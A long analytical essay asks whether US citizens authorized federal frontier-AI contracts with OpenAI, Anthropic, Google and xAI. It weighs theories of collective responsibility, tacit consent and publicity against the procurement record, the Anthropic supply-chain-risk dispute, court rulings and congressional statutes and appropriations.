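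Pasternak's book does argue for the step from membership to liability, though Steinhoff complained that she gave no argument for it. In a passage Collins quotes, Pasternak says that people who choose to act with others knowingly give up full control over the outcome, and so accept a share of the burden if things go badly as well as the credit if they go well. Collins doubts this because people usually act together to get more control over something they couldn't influence alone.

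The example of the Sudanese women supports Collins's point, and so does that of a citizen who votes only for candidates who want slower AI development. She never had control over the Pentagon's purchases and is trying to get a little. Pasternak's argument fits much better for people who gladly take part in public life and accept its results than for people who vote to prevent something.

There is also a factual question about how many people participate genuinely. Pasternak infers that most citizens of democracies do, based on surveys of how attached people feel to their country. Collins objects that people may feel strongly attached to a country and still leave if they could do so easily. Polls about AI won't settle this, since they don't cover whether people would rather not be citizens.

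### Who the state is

Holly Lawford-Smith's *Not in Their Name* (2019) defends the narrow conception of the state, which includes only the government's branches and their staff, not ordinary citizens. In Australia, the state in this sense is made up of roughly 300,000 people.

She argues that a group can be a moral agent only if it can form consistent judgments, respond to moral reasons and choose. A government has procedures for this, but citizens as a whole don't. If they decided everything by referendum, they might vote for lower taxes, higher spending and a balanced budget on the same day. They may share a vague commitment to democracy or the rule of law, but nothing as specific as a policy on buying AI.

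Collins and Lawford-Smith describe four questions one could ask to find out whether the citizens taken together are the agent:

- Do the citizens' decisions explain what the state does?
- Do the citizens have core goals or beliefs in common, and do these match the state's?
- Does each citizen have some influence through the state's own procedures?
- Did each citizen volunteer for her role?

Someone defending the Pentagon's AI contracts as the citizens' own acts could answer yes to the question about influence, since citizens can vote. It is harder to answer yes to the other questions, because the public never decided to buy frontier AI, people disagree about how fast it should develop, and few Americans chose their citizenship.

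Lawford-Smith accepts that voters in some sense commission their government together, though no single voter does. But she thinks responsibility can't pass from the citizens as a group to its members, because they aren't the right kind of group. Similarly, she thinks citizens are complicit only if their individual actions make a difference to what the state does, and one person's taxes almost certainly don't change which projects it funds.

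That last argument would excuse too many people. If a hundred people push a car off a cliff and ninety would have been enough, then nobody's push made a difference, but surely some of them are responsible for the wreck. Lawford-Smith might answer that the pushers all meant to wreck the car, whereas taxpayers put money into a common fund and have no say in where it goes. But then the pushers are responsible because of what they intended, not because of the difference each of them made.

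On Lawford-Smith's view, officials are culpable for an AI contract according to their role and influence. It matters who asked for the system, who signed, who saw the test results and who could have stopped the deal. A department head would therefore be far more culpable than a clerk. Ordinary citizens aren't culpable even for a contract that nearly all of them supported, so public attention and majority opposition don't affect their culpability. Lawford-Smith does not rule out that citizens have other kinds of responsibility, including a duty to help with repairs.

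Lawford-Smith's view has the awkward implication that a clerk who sorts mail at the Pentagon and has never heard of the contract is slightly culpable for it, while a taxpayer who reads about it and approves isn't culpable at all. She answers that the clerk chose to work for the state, while citizens usually have no choice about supporting it. This is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from who belongs to the state to who volunteered. Someone who shares Pasternak's outlook can also say that the state has a core of decision-makers and a periphery of citizens who support it. Many citizens feel ashamed when their government does something terrible, which would be rather confused if the state's acts had nothing to do with them. But people can also be ashamed of their parents, so the feeling doesn't prove much.

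### When silence counts

Consent is the plainest way to authorize something. Most people have never expressly agreed to be governed, so philosophers since John Locke have asked whether people agree tacitly, for instance by living in a country and using its roads. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forms and conditions* explains that inaction or silence can amount to consent, but only when it is a morally significant choice made in "a clear, noncoercive choice situation".

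A. John Simmons has a well-known example, which *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* retells. A company chairman announces that next week's board meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 am instead of the usual Thursday, and asks if anyone objects. Nobody says anything. The board members have consented to the new time, provided that certain conditions hold. Simmons gives five:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
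2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting.
3. It is clear when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and fairly easy to use.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person who objects.

A board member who stays silent hasn't consented if they are asleep, think the chairman is only making an announcement, or keep quiet because the chairman has threatened to ruin anyone who complains. In each case, something other than agreement explains the silence.

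Simmons used these conditions against Locke. People who live where they were born were never asked whether they consent, and most could refuse only by leaving, which would require great sacrifice. IAPSS's *Tacit Consent, Individual Will and Political Obligation* makes a related comparison with games, whose players accept the rules by deciding to play. Most citizens never make a comparable decision to join a state. Most political philosophers now agree that too few people have consented for consent to explain a general duty to obey.

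Some defenders of Locke use a less demanding idea of tacit consent, as a reasonable presumption that someone does in fact consent. On that reading, evidence such as polls could defeat the presumption. But Locke was concerned with consent to government, and a person can dislike an AI contract while accepting the government that signed it.

Simmons's conditions can also be applied to a single decision. For an AI deal, the relevant facts are then whether the public had notice and a fair chance to object. Silence isn't consent when people don't know that a question is open, so low salience matters a great deal here. Majority opposition matters too, but each objection withholds only the objector's own consent. If most people object and a few stay silent, the majority hasn't consented, but its objections don't cancel the consent of the few.

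### Secret contracts and public rules

Citizens can't object to what they are not allowed to know, and under the publicity requirement they can't authorize it either. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) quotes Dennis Thompson, who wrote that a government's policies and processes must be public "in order to secure the consent of the governed". It also quotes Kutz, whose work on complicity Pasternak borrowed, as saying that if his state denies him knowledge of its actions, he can't understand himself as either in harmony or at odds with it.

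A contract can be unknown to most citizens without being secret, because the notice may be in a public database that few people read. Kutz has discussed very obscure laws along with secret ones, but Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, argues that low-salience law is not secret law and isn't necessarily a problem. Nelson makes an exception for obscurity that undermines citizens' evident interest in being informed. If officials split a large AI purchase into dozens of small orders so that journalists wouldn't notice it, the result would be close to secrecy even if every order were public. It is also hard to blame public inattention when a news site has to sue for records, as The Intercept did.

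The usual reply to the publicity requirement is that citizens can authorize a secret practice through a public rule. The Monkey Cage's *Trump says that classified leaks are devastating America* (2017) gives the example of police who use informants, unmarked cars and wiretaps against drug gangs. Citizens can approve of these methods in general without knowing whose phone the police are tapping. If they did know, the gang would probably find out too.

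*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* supports this reply with an argument about authority. A valid law, like a ruling by Stilz's public judge, binds people because of its source rather than its merits. Philosophers call such authority "content-independent". The article argues that if a policy's merits don't affect its authority, citizens needn't know the details to authorize it. They authorize the rules under which officials make policy, and those rules can permit secrecy. Officials must stay within the limits citizens set, and there must be some way to hold them to account, such as releasing the files later.

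Even then, the state lacks the authority to keep some secrets. The article follows Amy Gutmann and Thompson in calling a secret deep if citizens don't know that it exists, and shallow if they know it exists but not what it is. (Pasternak's test, by contrast, is whether citizens would still recognize the activity as part of the common project.) Classifying a document is an instruction to keep away from it, and the article accepts that an instruction can't have authority over people who never receive it. So a state can have the authority to withhold the terms of an AI contract that the public knows about, but not to hide the whole program from everyone.

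The argument doesn't justify its step from obedience to authorization. A soldier may have to obey an order regardless of its content without being its author. Content-independence can explain why our citizen should respect a decision she would have rejected, but something else has to make the decision hers. According to this reply, that is the public rule.

How much a rule covers depends on what people could reasonably have understood it to permit, and on whether anyone outside the agency can check that officials have kept to it. People who accepted wiretaps on suspected drug dealers have not obviously accepted software that monitors everyone's calls, although an official could describe both as covert surveillance. A rule that lets the Pentagon classify contracts covers a secret purchase of radios, and probably a model that sorts satellite images, but whether it covers secret funding for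 models that might escape human control is much less clear.

| Theory | What it requires | Does low salience matter? | Does majority opposition matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stilz and Parrish | A state that meets a minimum standard (Stilz) or provides what people need (Parrish) | Not on its own | Not on its own, though for Parrish dissenters owe less |
| Beerbohm | Contributing to an injustice through a democratic role | Partly; it excuses people who couldn't have known better | Only if people act on it |
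| Pasternak | Knowing and genuine participation in the state | No, unless it results from deception | No |
| Lawford-Smith | Holding office in the state or working for it | No; ordinary citizens aren't culpable anyway | No, for the same reason |
| Simmons on tacit consent | A clear call for consent and a fair chance to object | Yes | Yes, for each person who objects |
| Publicity requirement | Access to knowledge of what the state does | Not unless officials cause it by hiding things | Not directly |
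| Consent to a public rule | A known rule, limits and some way to check | Only if people don't know the rule | Only if people oppose the rule itself |

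## How the deals are made and who sets their terms

How the government makes these deals determines whether citizens have a public rule to consent to, or a fair chance to object. The American deals are fairly well documented, partly because one of the companies sued and the government had to submit its emails to a court.

### Direction from the White House

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, three days after returning to office. It made "global AI dominance" a goal of US policy and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for reaching it. The White House released the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes the plan as a notable shift from the more cautious policies of the Biden years, with an emphasis on removing regulations and building infrastructure.

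On the day the plan came out, Trump also signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and to write those standards into contracts. The president therefore attached public conditions to federal AI purchases, but they concern political bias and have little to do with how fast AI develops or whether anyone can control it.

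Neither order picks a supplier or sets a price, and agencies were using frontier AI before either was issued. Intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in 2023 to study generative AI. After almost 18 months, the task force broadly endorsed the technology, with many precautions, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. The policy therefore spans two presidents from different parties, which makes it hard to trace to one election. A defender can say it looks more like a settled judgment of the state than one president's whim.

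### A $200 million deal that committed $2 million

In June 2025 the Pentagon hired OpenAI to build prototypes of frontier AI for both warfighting and office work. It used an other transaction agreement, which falls outside most standard procurement rules. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a way to settle disputes. Under an other transaction agreement, the parties negotiate both for themselves, within the limits of federal law (Tillipman 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

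The deal has two very different price tags. Its ceiling, the most it may pay, is $200 million. Its obligation, the money legally committed so far, was $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the ceiling. At the end of March 2026, more than nine months later, the contract record in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* still showed about $2.0 million obligated. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. (The record lists the potential value of the award as $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the start, and also reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a value of $200 million. A citizen who looked up the deal could be forgiven for not knowing how big it was.)

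Someone who asks whether citizens authorized "a $200 million contract" is asking about a spending limit, and officials have so far committed citizens to only a small fraction of that amount. The limit still matters because it settles in advance how much officials may spend under the same agreement.

Based on figures up to March 2026, the OpenAI award looks much like big Pentagon technology contracts that have huge headline values but guarantee only a small part of the money. Breaking Defense, however, contrasted the award with such contracts.

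A Pentagon official said the prototypes would include AI "agents" that carry out routine tasks for staff. OpenAI said every use had to follow its usage policies, which prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI was therefore still setting some of the limits on the military's use of its product in mid-2025.

Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a two-year agreement with the same $200 million ceiling in July. The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but each award was below the size at which the Pentagon must notify Congress in advance. The full $200 million would have been 2% of the $10 billion in annual recurring revenue that OpenAI claimed, which supports the defenders' point that the companies would build their models without the Pentagon. But the awards may be worth more than their cash value, because other customers can see that the military trusts the product and the company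 gets a head start on the next contract.

### Frontier AI for a dollar

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced an agreement with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches. OpenAI, Google and xAI made similar government-wide deals that year. OpenAI and Anthropic charged a dollar per agency, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents.

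The companies presumably hope that agencies will come to rely on the products and later pay full price. These deals are hard to reconcile with any theory that connects citizens to their state through taxes. If a purchase is partly a citizen's because she helped pay for it, she has almost no connection to one that costs 42 cents. The power to refuse money also gives Congress little control over such a small purchase. The companies mostly gain the government as a customer, and with that a kind of endorsement.

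### Reading the spending totals

Much larger numbers are also in circulation. Denford and colleagues searched federal contracts for descriptions that contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and reported these totals:

| Report year | Period covered | Obligated | Potential value | Share obligated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% |
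| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Potential value has grown much faster than obligations, so a growing share of the headline total is money that officials may spend but haven't committed. Obligations in the 2026 report are more than ten times those in the 2024 report, but only about seven times as large per month, because the 2026 report covers a longer period.

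The 2026 article's figures for 2024 appear inconsistent. It gives 489 as the number of contracts in the whole 2024 dataset, but 657 for the Defense Department alone. The larger number may include older contracts that were still running. The article also reports that the potential value of Defense Department contracts rose 1,605%, from $4.3 billion in 2024 to $90.7 billion in 2026, but the rise between those figures is about 2,000%. A rise of 1,605% would need a 2024 figure of about $5.3 billion, more than the $4.6 billion reported for all agencies together. Spending rose enormously on any of these baselines, but the exact percentages are too unreliable to quote.

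**These totals also cover far more than frontier AI.** They include any contract labeled as AI, whatever the software, and miss purchases of frontier models whose descriptions don't mention AI. Even at their full ceilings, the four 2025 awards would be less than 1% of the $91.8 billion. Critics who object that the public never authorized $91.8 billion for frontier AI therefore misread what the total covers.

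### "Any lawful use"

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. A company that signs such a contract can't forbid lawful uses. Hegseth also told the department to use models free from company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman thinks these policies can reasonably be read to include technical safeguards, such as a model's refusal of certain requests.

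The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the work of getting AI models to reliably do what people intend, and many people who want slower development worry about it. So someone in government did consider our citizen's concern, and decided that delay would be worse. On Stilz's view, this probably strengthens the case that the contracts carry citizens' authorization. But the section on responsible AI is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which gives little reason to think that the doubters were heard at length.

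GSA then proposed something similar for civilian agencies. Its draft clause would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses based on the vendor's policies.

### The break with Anthropic

Anthropic's contracts already contained two limits that the new policy ruled out. In the fall of 2025, during talks about using Claude on the Pentagon's AI portal, officials asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. The company agreed to drop most, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would select and kill targets without a person deciding. It said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

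The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon had also worked under the limits for some time, and while they were in force it had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Congress created the supply chain risk label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first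 treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, also in a post. Agencies began to act within hours, without a prior hearing or comment period. GSA suspended Anthropic's models, the government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff received an internal message, citing the president, to cancel everything "ASAP".

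Officials didn't treat the break as complete, however. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in the memo that justified the designation, Michael had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. The court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. This record poses some difficulty for theories that hold citizens answerable for their state's judgments. If the state judged Anthropic both a grave threat and a nearly suitable supplier in the same week, it is hard to say which judgment its citizens should answer for.

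### OpenAI's replacement deal

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, negotiated over a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the baseline. For surveillance and autonomous weapons, the published language refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Eight months earlier, the company was saying that its rules prohibited using its products for weapons.

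Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. On March 2, Altman announced amendments. The new text says that the Pentagon shall not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services.

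Tillipman doubts that the amendment prohibits very much. The reference to applicable laws leaves the Pentagon to interpret those laws, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for incidental surveillance. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign spy network and get back a list of Americans who have written to people in the network, without having intended to watch Americans.

OpenAI puts more weight on its "safety stack". Under it, the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI controls access and monitoring, and its own security-cleared staff are involved. This could stop a forbidden use before it happens, which contract language can't do. But if the safeguards block something lawful, it isn't clear whether they or the promise to allow any lawful use would take precedence. Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

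The backlash changed the terms, so ordinary people had some influence, but they had it as customers and employees rather than as citizens. A Canadian who canceled a subscription put the same pressure on OpenAI as an American who did, and a retired American who had never used a chatbot put none. This influence is a poor substitute for the control that a principal has over an agent. The pressure also did not last. Google made an agreement with the Pentagon in April, and the department had plenty of suppliers.

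### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that officials had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair procedure and gone beyond the statute, which gave Hegseth no power to order a general boycott by contractors. She also wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and she rejected the claim that Trump had no authority to issue his directive, because Anthropic hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers.

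The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude so that it wouldn't perform national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems.

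Neither case is over. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction was also still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

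If Huseby is right that a government exceeds its mandate when it acts illegally, these rulings are relevant to authorization, because citizens would not have authorized a boycott that Hegseth had no power to order. But the cases are about punishing a company for refusing, so they don't settle whether citizens authorized the deals that other companies accepted. A final win for Anthropic would leave OpenAI's contract unchanged.

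### Who was asked

Before it wrote the AI Action Plan, the White House invited public comments and received more than 10,000. This step most resembles Simmons's board meeting, because it had a definite period for objecting and an easy way to do it. But the White House asked what the plan should contain, not whether anyone objected to hiring OpenAI. The Pentagon did that after the comment period closed and a month before the plan came out, so people who stayed silent had no reason to think their silence would commit them to a contract.

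GSA also took comments on its AI clause, which was a more specific consultation because it concerned terms that will appear in real contracts. But few people outside the contracting business read draft procurement clauses. GSA then issued the clause as a deviation, which lets an agency use terms that differ from the standing regulation without first rewriting it. The comments may have improved the clause, but they don't show that the wider public accepted it.

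Other terms never reached the public in any form. In August 2026, reports emerged of unpublished safety arrangements between the White House and AI companies. The arrangements may well be good, but a citizen who wants more careful development would presumably like to know what her government has asked the companies to do. Because the public now knows the arrangements exist, they are shallow secrets in Gutmann and Thompson's sense. A public rule could therefore cover them in principle, but someone would have to identify that rule.

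### Regulation by contract

Tillipman's broader complaint is that the United States has begun to regulate military AI by contract. Officials and individual companies now privately negotiate questions about surveillance and lethal targeting that a legislature might have debated and settled by statute. She argues that such agreements were never designed to provide public deliberation, democratic accountability or lasting rules.

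A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If one company insists on a limit, the Pentagon can go to another. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, probably xAI, would tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." The strictest supplier therefore can't set the rule for everyone the way a statute could. Terms can also change quickly, as OpenAI's did within days of the announcement.

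Enforcement is weak too. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms usually has to keep working and seek money afterward. Other transaction agreements don't fall under the law that sets up this process, so a company has only the remedies it bargained for. It might end the contract, but by then the forbidden use has already happened. The company that built the model also may not hold the contract. Claude reached classified networks through a system run by the software firm Palantir, which puts another private agreement between the citizen and the model.

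Ending the contract may not be a real option during a war. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude during operations in Iran, and that if Anthropic had told them to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Some of this is less damaging than it sounds. As Tillipman accepts, the Constitution and the surveillance statutes bind the government whatever a contract says, so a missing clause doesn't make an illegal search legal. Durable rules also have a drawback when the technology changes every few months, since a detailed statute about the models of 2024 would be a nuisance by now. A defender of the contracts could reasonably prefer terms that officials can revise in a week.

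The lack of durability is a serious problem for authorization, though, because people can consent to a public rule only if it stays in place long enough for them to learn what it is. OpenAI published excerpts of its agreement and changed them a few days later, without saying what kind of contract it was. Nobody could have formed a view of the first version in time for it to matter. This counts heavily against theories that require consent or publicity but hardly at all against Stilz's.

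### The elected side of the table

The administration also makes a democratic argument. In his post about Anthropic, Hegseth wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump made the same point more forcefully. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes it more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

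This is a good argument against a company, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. If a company's usage policy decides what the army may do, a private firm is making part of defense policy, and no citizen gave it that job. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Such a call could delay a general's response to a missile attack. Amodei himself said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

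Anthropic can answer that refusing to sell something for a particular purpose isn't giving orders. A locksmith who won't open your neighbor's door leaves you free to hire another. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. This answer works as long as other suppliers exist. If only one company had a model good enough for the job, its refusal would come close to a veto.

The administration's argument is much less effective against Tillipman, who wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, because members of Congress are elected too. Even if the president has a better claim than a software company to decide how the army uses AI, it doesn't follow that he has a better claim than Congress, or that voters gave him this power when they elected him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*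 describes the case as a dispute over whether the department or a private company decides which functions are safe for AI. The elected side should usually win a dispute between those two, but this description leaves out Congress.

Another problem is who decides what "lawful" means. Tillipman objects that the government interprets the law, acts on its interpretation and has shown what happens to a contractor who disagrees. Stilz could reply that interpreting the law is the state's job, and that a company shouldn't act as a rival judge. But the state she describes decides through public institutions, including courts that can overrule officials. In an AI contract, the Pentagon is one of the parties and also the first to decide what the contract permits. The company can challenge that decision, but only gets a review months after the Pentagon has acted on it.

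The democratic standing of the phrase "any lawful use" also depends on the laws behind it. If Congress has considered a use of AI and allowed it, an official who insists on that use is carrying out a decision by elected representatives. But if Congress passed the relevant law before anyone foresaw the technology, "lawful" may mean only that nobody has forbidden the use yet.

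## Whether Congress has authorized the deals

Congress never voted on the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but it rarely votes on individual contracts, so the lack of a vote is weak evidence that it didn't authorize them. Congress usually authorizes officials in advance, through general statutes, to make contracts, and funds them through broad appropriations that let agencies choose the projects. Whether it authorized the AI deals depends on whether those statutes and appropriations cover them. If they don't, voters' authorization of Congress does little to authorize the deals.

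### A power older than the companies

The Pentagon's power to make agreements like OpenAI's comes from a federal law, 10 U.S.C. 4022, titled *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It lets officials run prototype projects that would make the department's staff more effective or improve its equipment. The definition of a prototype includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", which fits trying out a company's existing chatbot with Pentagon staff.

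Congress added this section in November 2015, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its founding, so nobody who voted for it can have been thinking of frontier AI contracts. Congress has amended the section in most years since, however, often to make it broader or easier to use, so the timing of the original vote is not a good argument for our citizen. In 2017 Congress told the defense secretary to set a preference for such agreements in suitable research and prototyping programs. In December 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, it lowered the rank of the official who has to approve a prototype agreement worth between $100 million and $500 million. That version was in force when the Pentagon made its four AI awards in mid-2025.

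### What the committees hear about

The section's approval and notice rules depend on what officials expect an agreement to cost, including all options:

| Agreement | Expected cost | Who must approve in writing | What the defense committees receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Up to $100 million | Nobody, under this rule | Nothing |
| Prototype | Over $100 million, up to $500 million | Head of the office doing the buying | Nothing |
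| Prototype | Over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | Notice at least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production | Over $100 million | A senior acquisition or research official | Notice when officials use the power |

(At a few agencies, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, the director gives the approval for prototypes.)

If officials expected to spend the full $200 million on each of the four awards, each needed a written determination that it met the section's conditions and that this kind of agreement was essential to the project's success. The section doesn't require anyone to send that determination to Congress. The combined $800 million is well above the threshold for notifying Congress, but that threshold applies to each transaction separately. If officials expected to spend less than $100 million on a company, which is possible given how little they had committed to OpenAI,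 that award didn't even need the determination.

This looks a bit like evasion, but hiring several rival suppliers is also an ordinary way to avoid depending on one. According to Mondaq's *AI Implications in Senate and House Committees Versions of FY 2026 NDAA*, the Pentagon publicly announced the awards on July 14, 2025, five days after the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted 26 to 1 for that year's defense policy bill. The senators writing the Pentagon's AI rules could read about the deals in the news, but they didn't get a month to ask questions beforehand.

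If the Pentagon had made one $800 million agreement with one company, the committees could have used that month to complain, hold a hearing or draft a restriction, but officials could still have signed it without a vote in Congress.

Congress is more likely to hear about the later stages of a deal. If companies competed for a prototype agreement and the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the same company a production contract without a new competition. If that contract exceeds $100 million, the Pentagon must tell the committees, but only when it acts. Agreements that pay more than $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the company's records. There are exceptions for firms new to government audits, and officials can waive the requirement if they notify Congress before signing.

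A dollar threshold is poorly suited to AI because a software license can give an entire department access to a model for very little money. A $600 million project to improve radios, by contrast, would get a month's notice. This section doesn't cover the civilian agencies' deals at a dollar or less, but no rule based on price would have covered them anyway.

### Money without instructions

The other half of Congress's approval is funding. A draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would give the Army $56,052,343,000 for active-duty pay and related costs in one long sentence. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the total at about $1.07 trillion. It lists priorities for extra money, including munitions, drones and shipbuilding, but doesn't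 name AI. The ceilings of all four awards, paid in full, would come to less than 0.1% of that total. A member who votes for a bill this large approves four such awards only in the sense that its total is enough to cover them.

Congressional committees attach tables that divide the money among programs, and Congress sometimes makes these tables binding. But a line in a table for AI research funds a purpose and does not have to name a supplier.

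The year of the awards offers even less evidence of authorization. In fiscal 2025, the military spent an entire year under a continuing resolution for the first time in its history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. A continuing resolution is a stopgap law that mostly extends earlier funding, and members often vote for one just to keep the government open. Congress began fiscal 2027 with another stopgap, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) identifies as Public Law 119-103.

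A lump-sum appropriation can still give an agency all the legal permission it needs. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court considered a program for disabled Native American children in the Southwest. The Indian Health Service had paid for the program out of a lump sum, then ended its clinical services to use the staff elsewhere. Congress had heard about the program at hearings but never wrote it into an appropriation. The justices ruled unanimously that courts couldn't review how the agency divided up its lump sum, because such a sum is meant to let an agency adapt as circumstances change. They also ruled that statements in committee reports didn't bind the agency.

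If an agency can drop a children's program without asking Congress, it can presumably take up a chatbot. Ordinary agency gives the same answer, since a broker with a free hand can buy stocks the client has never heard of. Discretion within limits is a kind of authorization, so it doesn't matter that few members of Congress had OpenAI in mind. **What matters is where the limits are.**

### When paying for something isn't approving it

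*Ex parte Endo* (1944) limits what a lump-sum appropriation can authorize. Mitsuye Endo was an American citizen whom the government held in a camp for Japanese Americans, although it conceded that she was loyal. The government argued that Congress had approved such detention by funding the agency that ran the camps. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled that she should go free. It accepted that Congress can approve a practice by paying for it, but said the appropriation must "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is ...". The agency's appropriation was a lump sum for the whole program, and Congress could pay to look after people in the camps without approving every part of that program.

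The difference in stakes helps reconcile *Endo* and *Vigil*. In *Vigil*, the Indian Health Service was choosing among options that were clearly within its authority. In *Endo*, the camp authorities were locking up a loyal citizen, and the Court wanted much clearer evidence that Congress had meant to allow that.

The pair supports a plausible moral rule that the more a purchase puts at risk, the more specific the approval has to be. A lump-sum appropriation is enough for a tool that drafts memos. If a model sifts through the private messages of Americans who are not suspected of anything, one would want evidence that Congress had considered and accepted the practice.

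Our citizen worries most that frontier models might escape human control. *Endo* probably wouldn't help her in court, because the Pentagon doesn't take away anyone's liberty when it pays a company to improve a model. But if the models really might escape control, it would be odd to require clear approval for detaining one person but not for endangering everybody. American law has a similar rule, the "major questions" doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. Courts have mostly used it against agencies that regulate people, though, not agencies that buy things.

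Defenders of the contracts can answer that anything becomes a major question if one assumes the worst about it. Somebody has to judge which dangers are serious enough, and Congress delegates to officials partly so that they will make such judgments. This is a fair point when the danger is disputed, but it is weaker if the officials judging the danger also want the product.

### Jackson's three categories

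Lawyers who want to know how much backing a president has from Congress usually start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him, and Justice Robert Jackson, in a separate opinion, sorted presidential acts into three categories:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorization. Presidential power is then at its greatest.
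2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the answer may depend on events.
3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. Presidential power is then at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already chosen other ways to deal with strikes.

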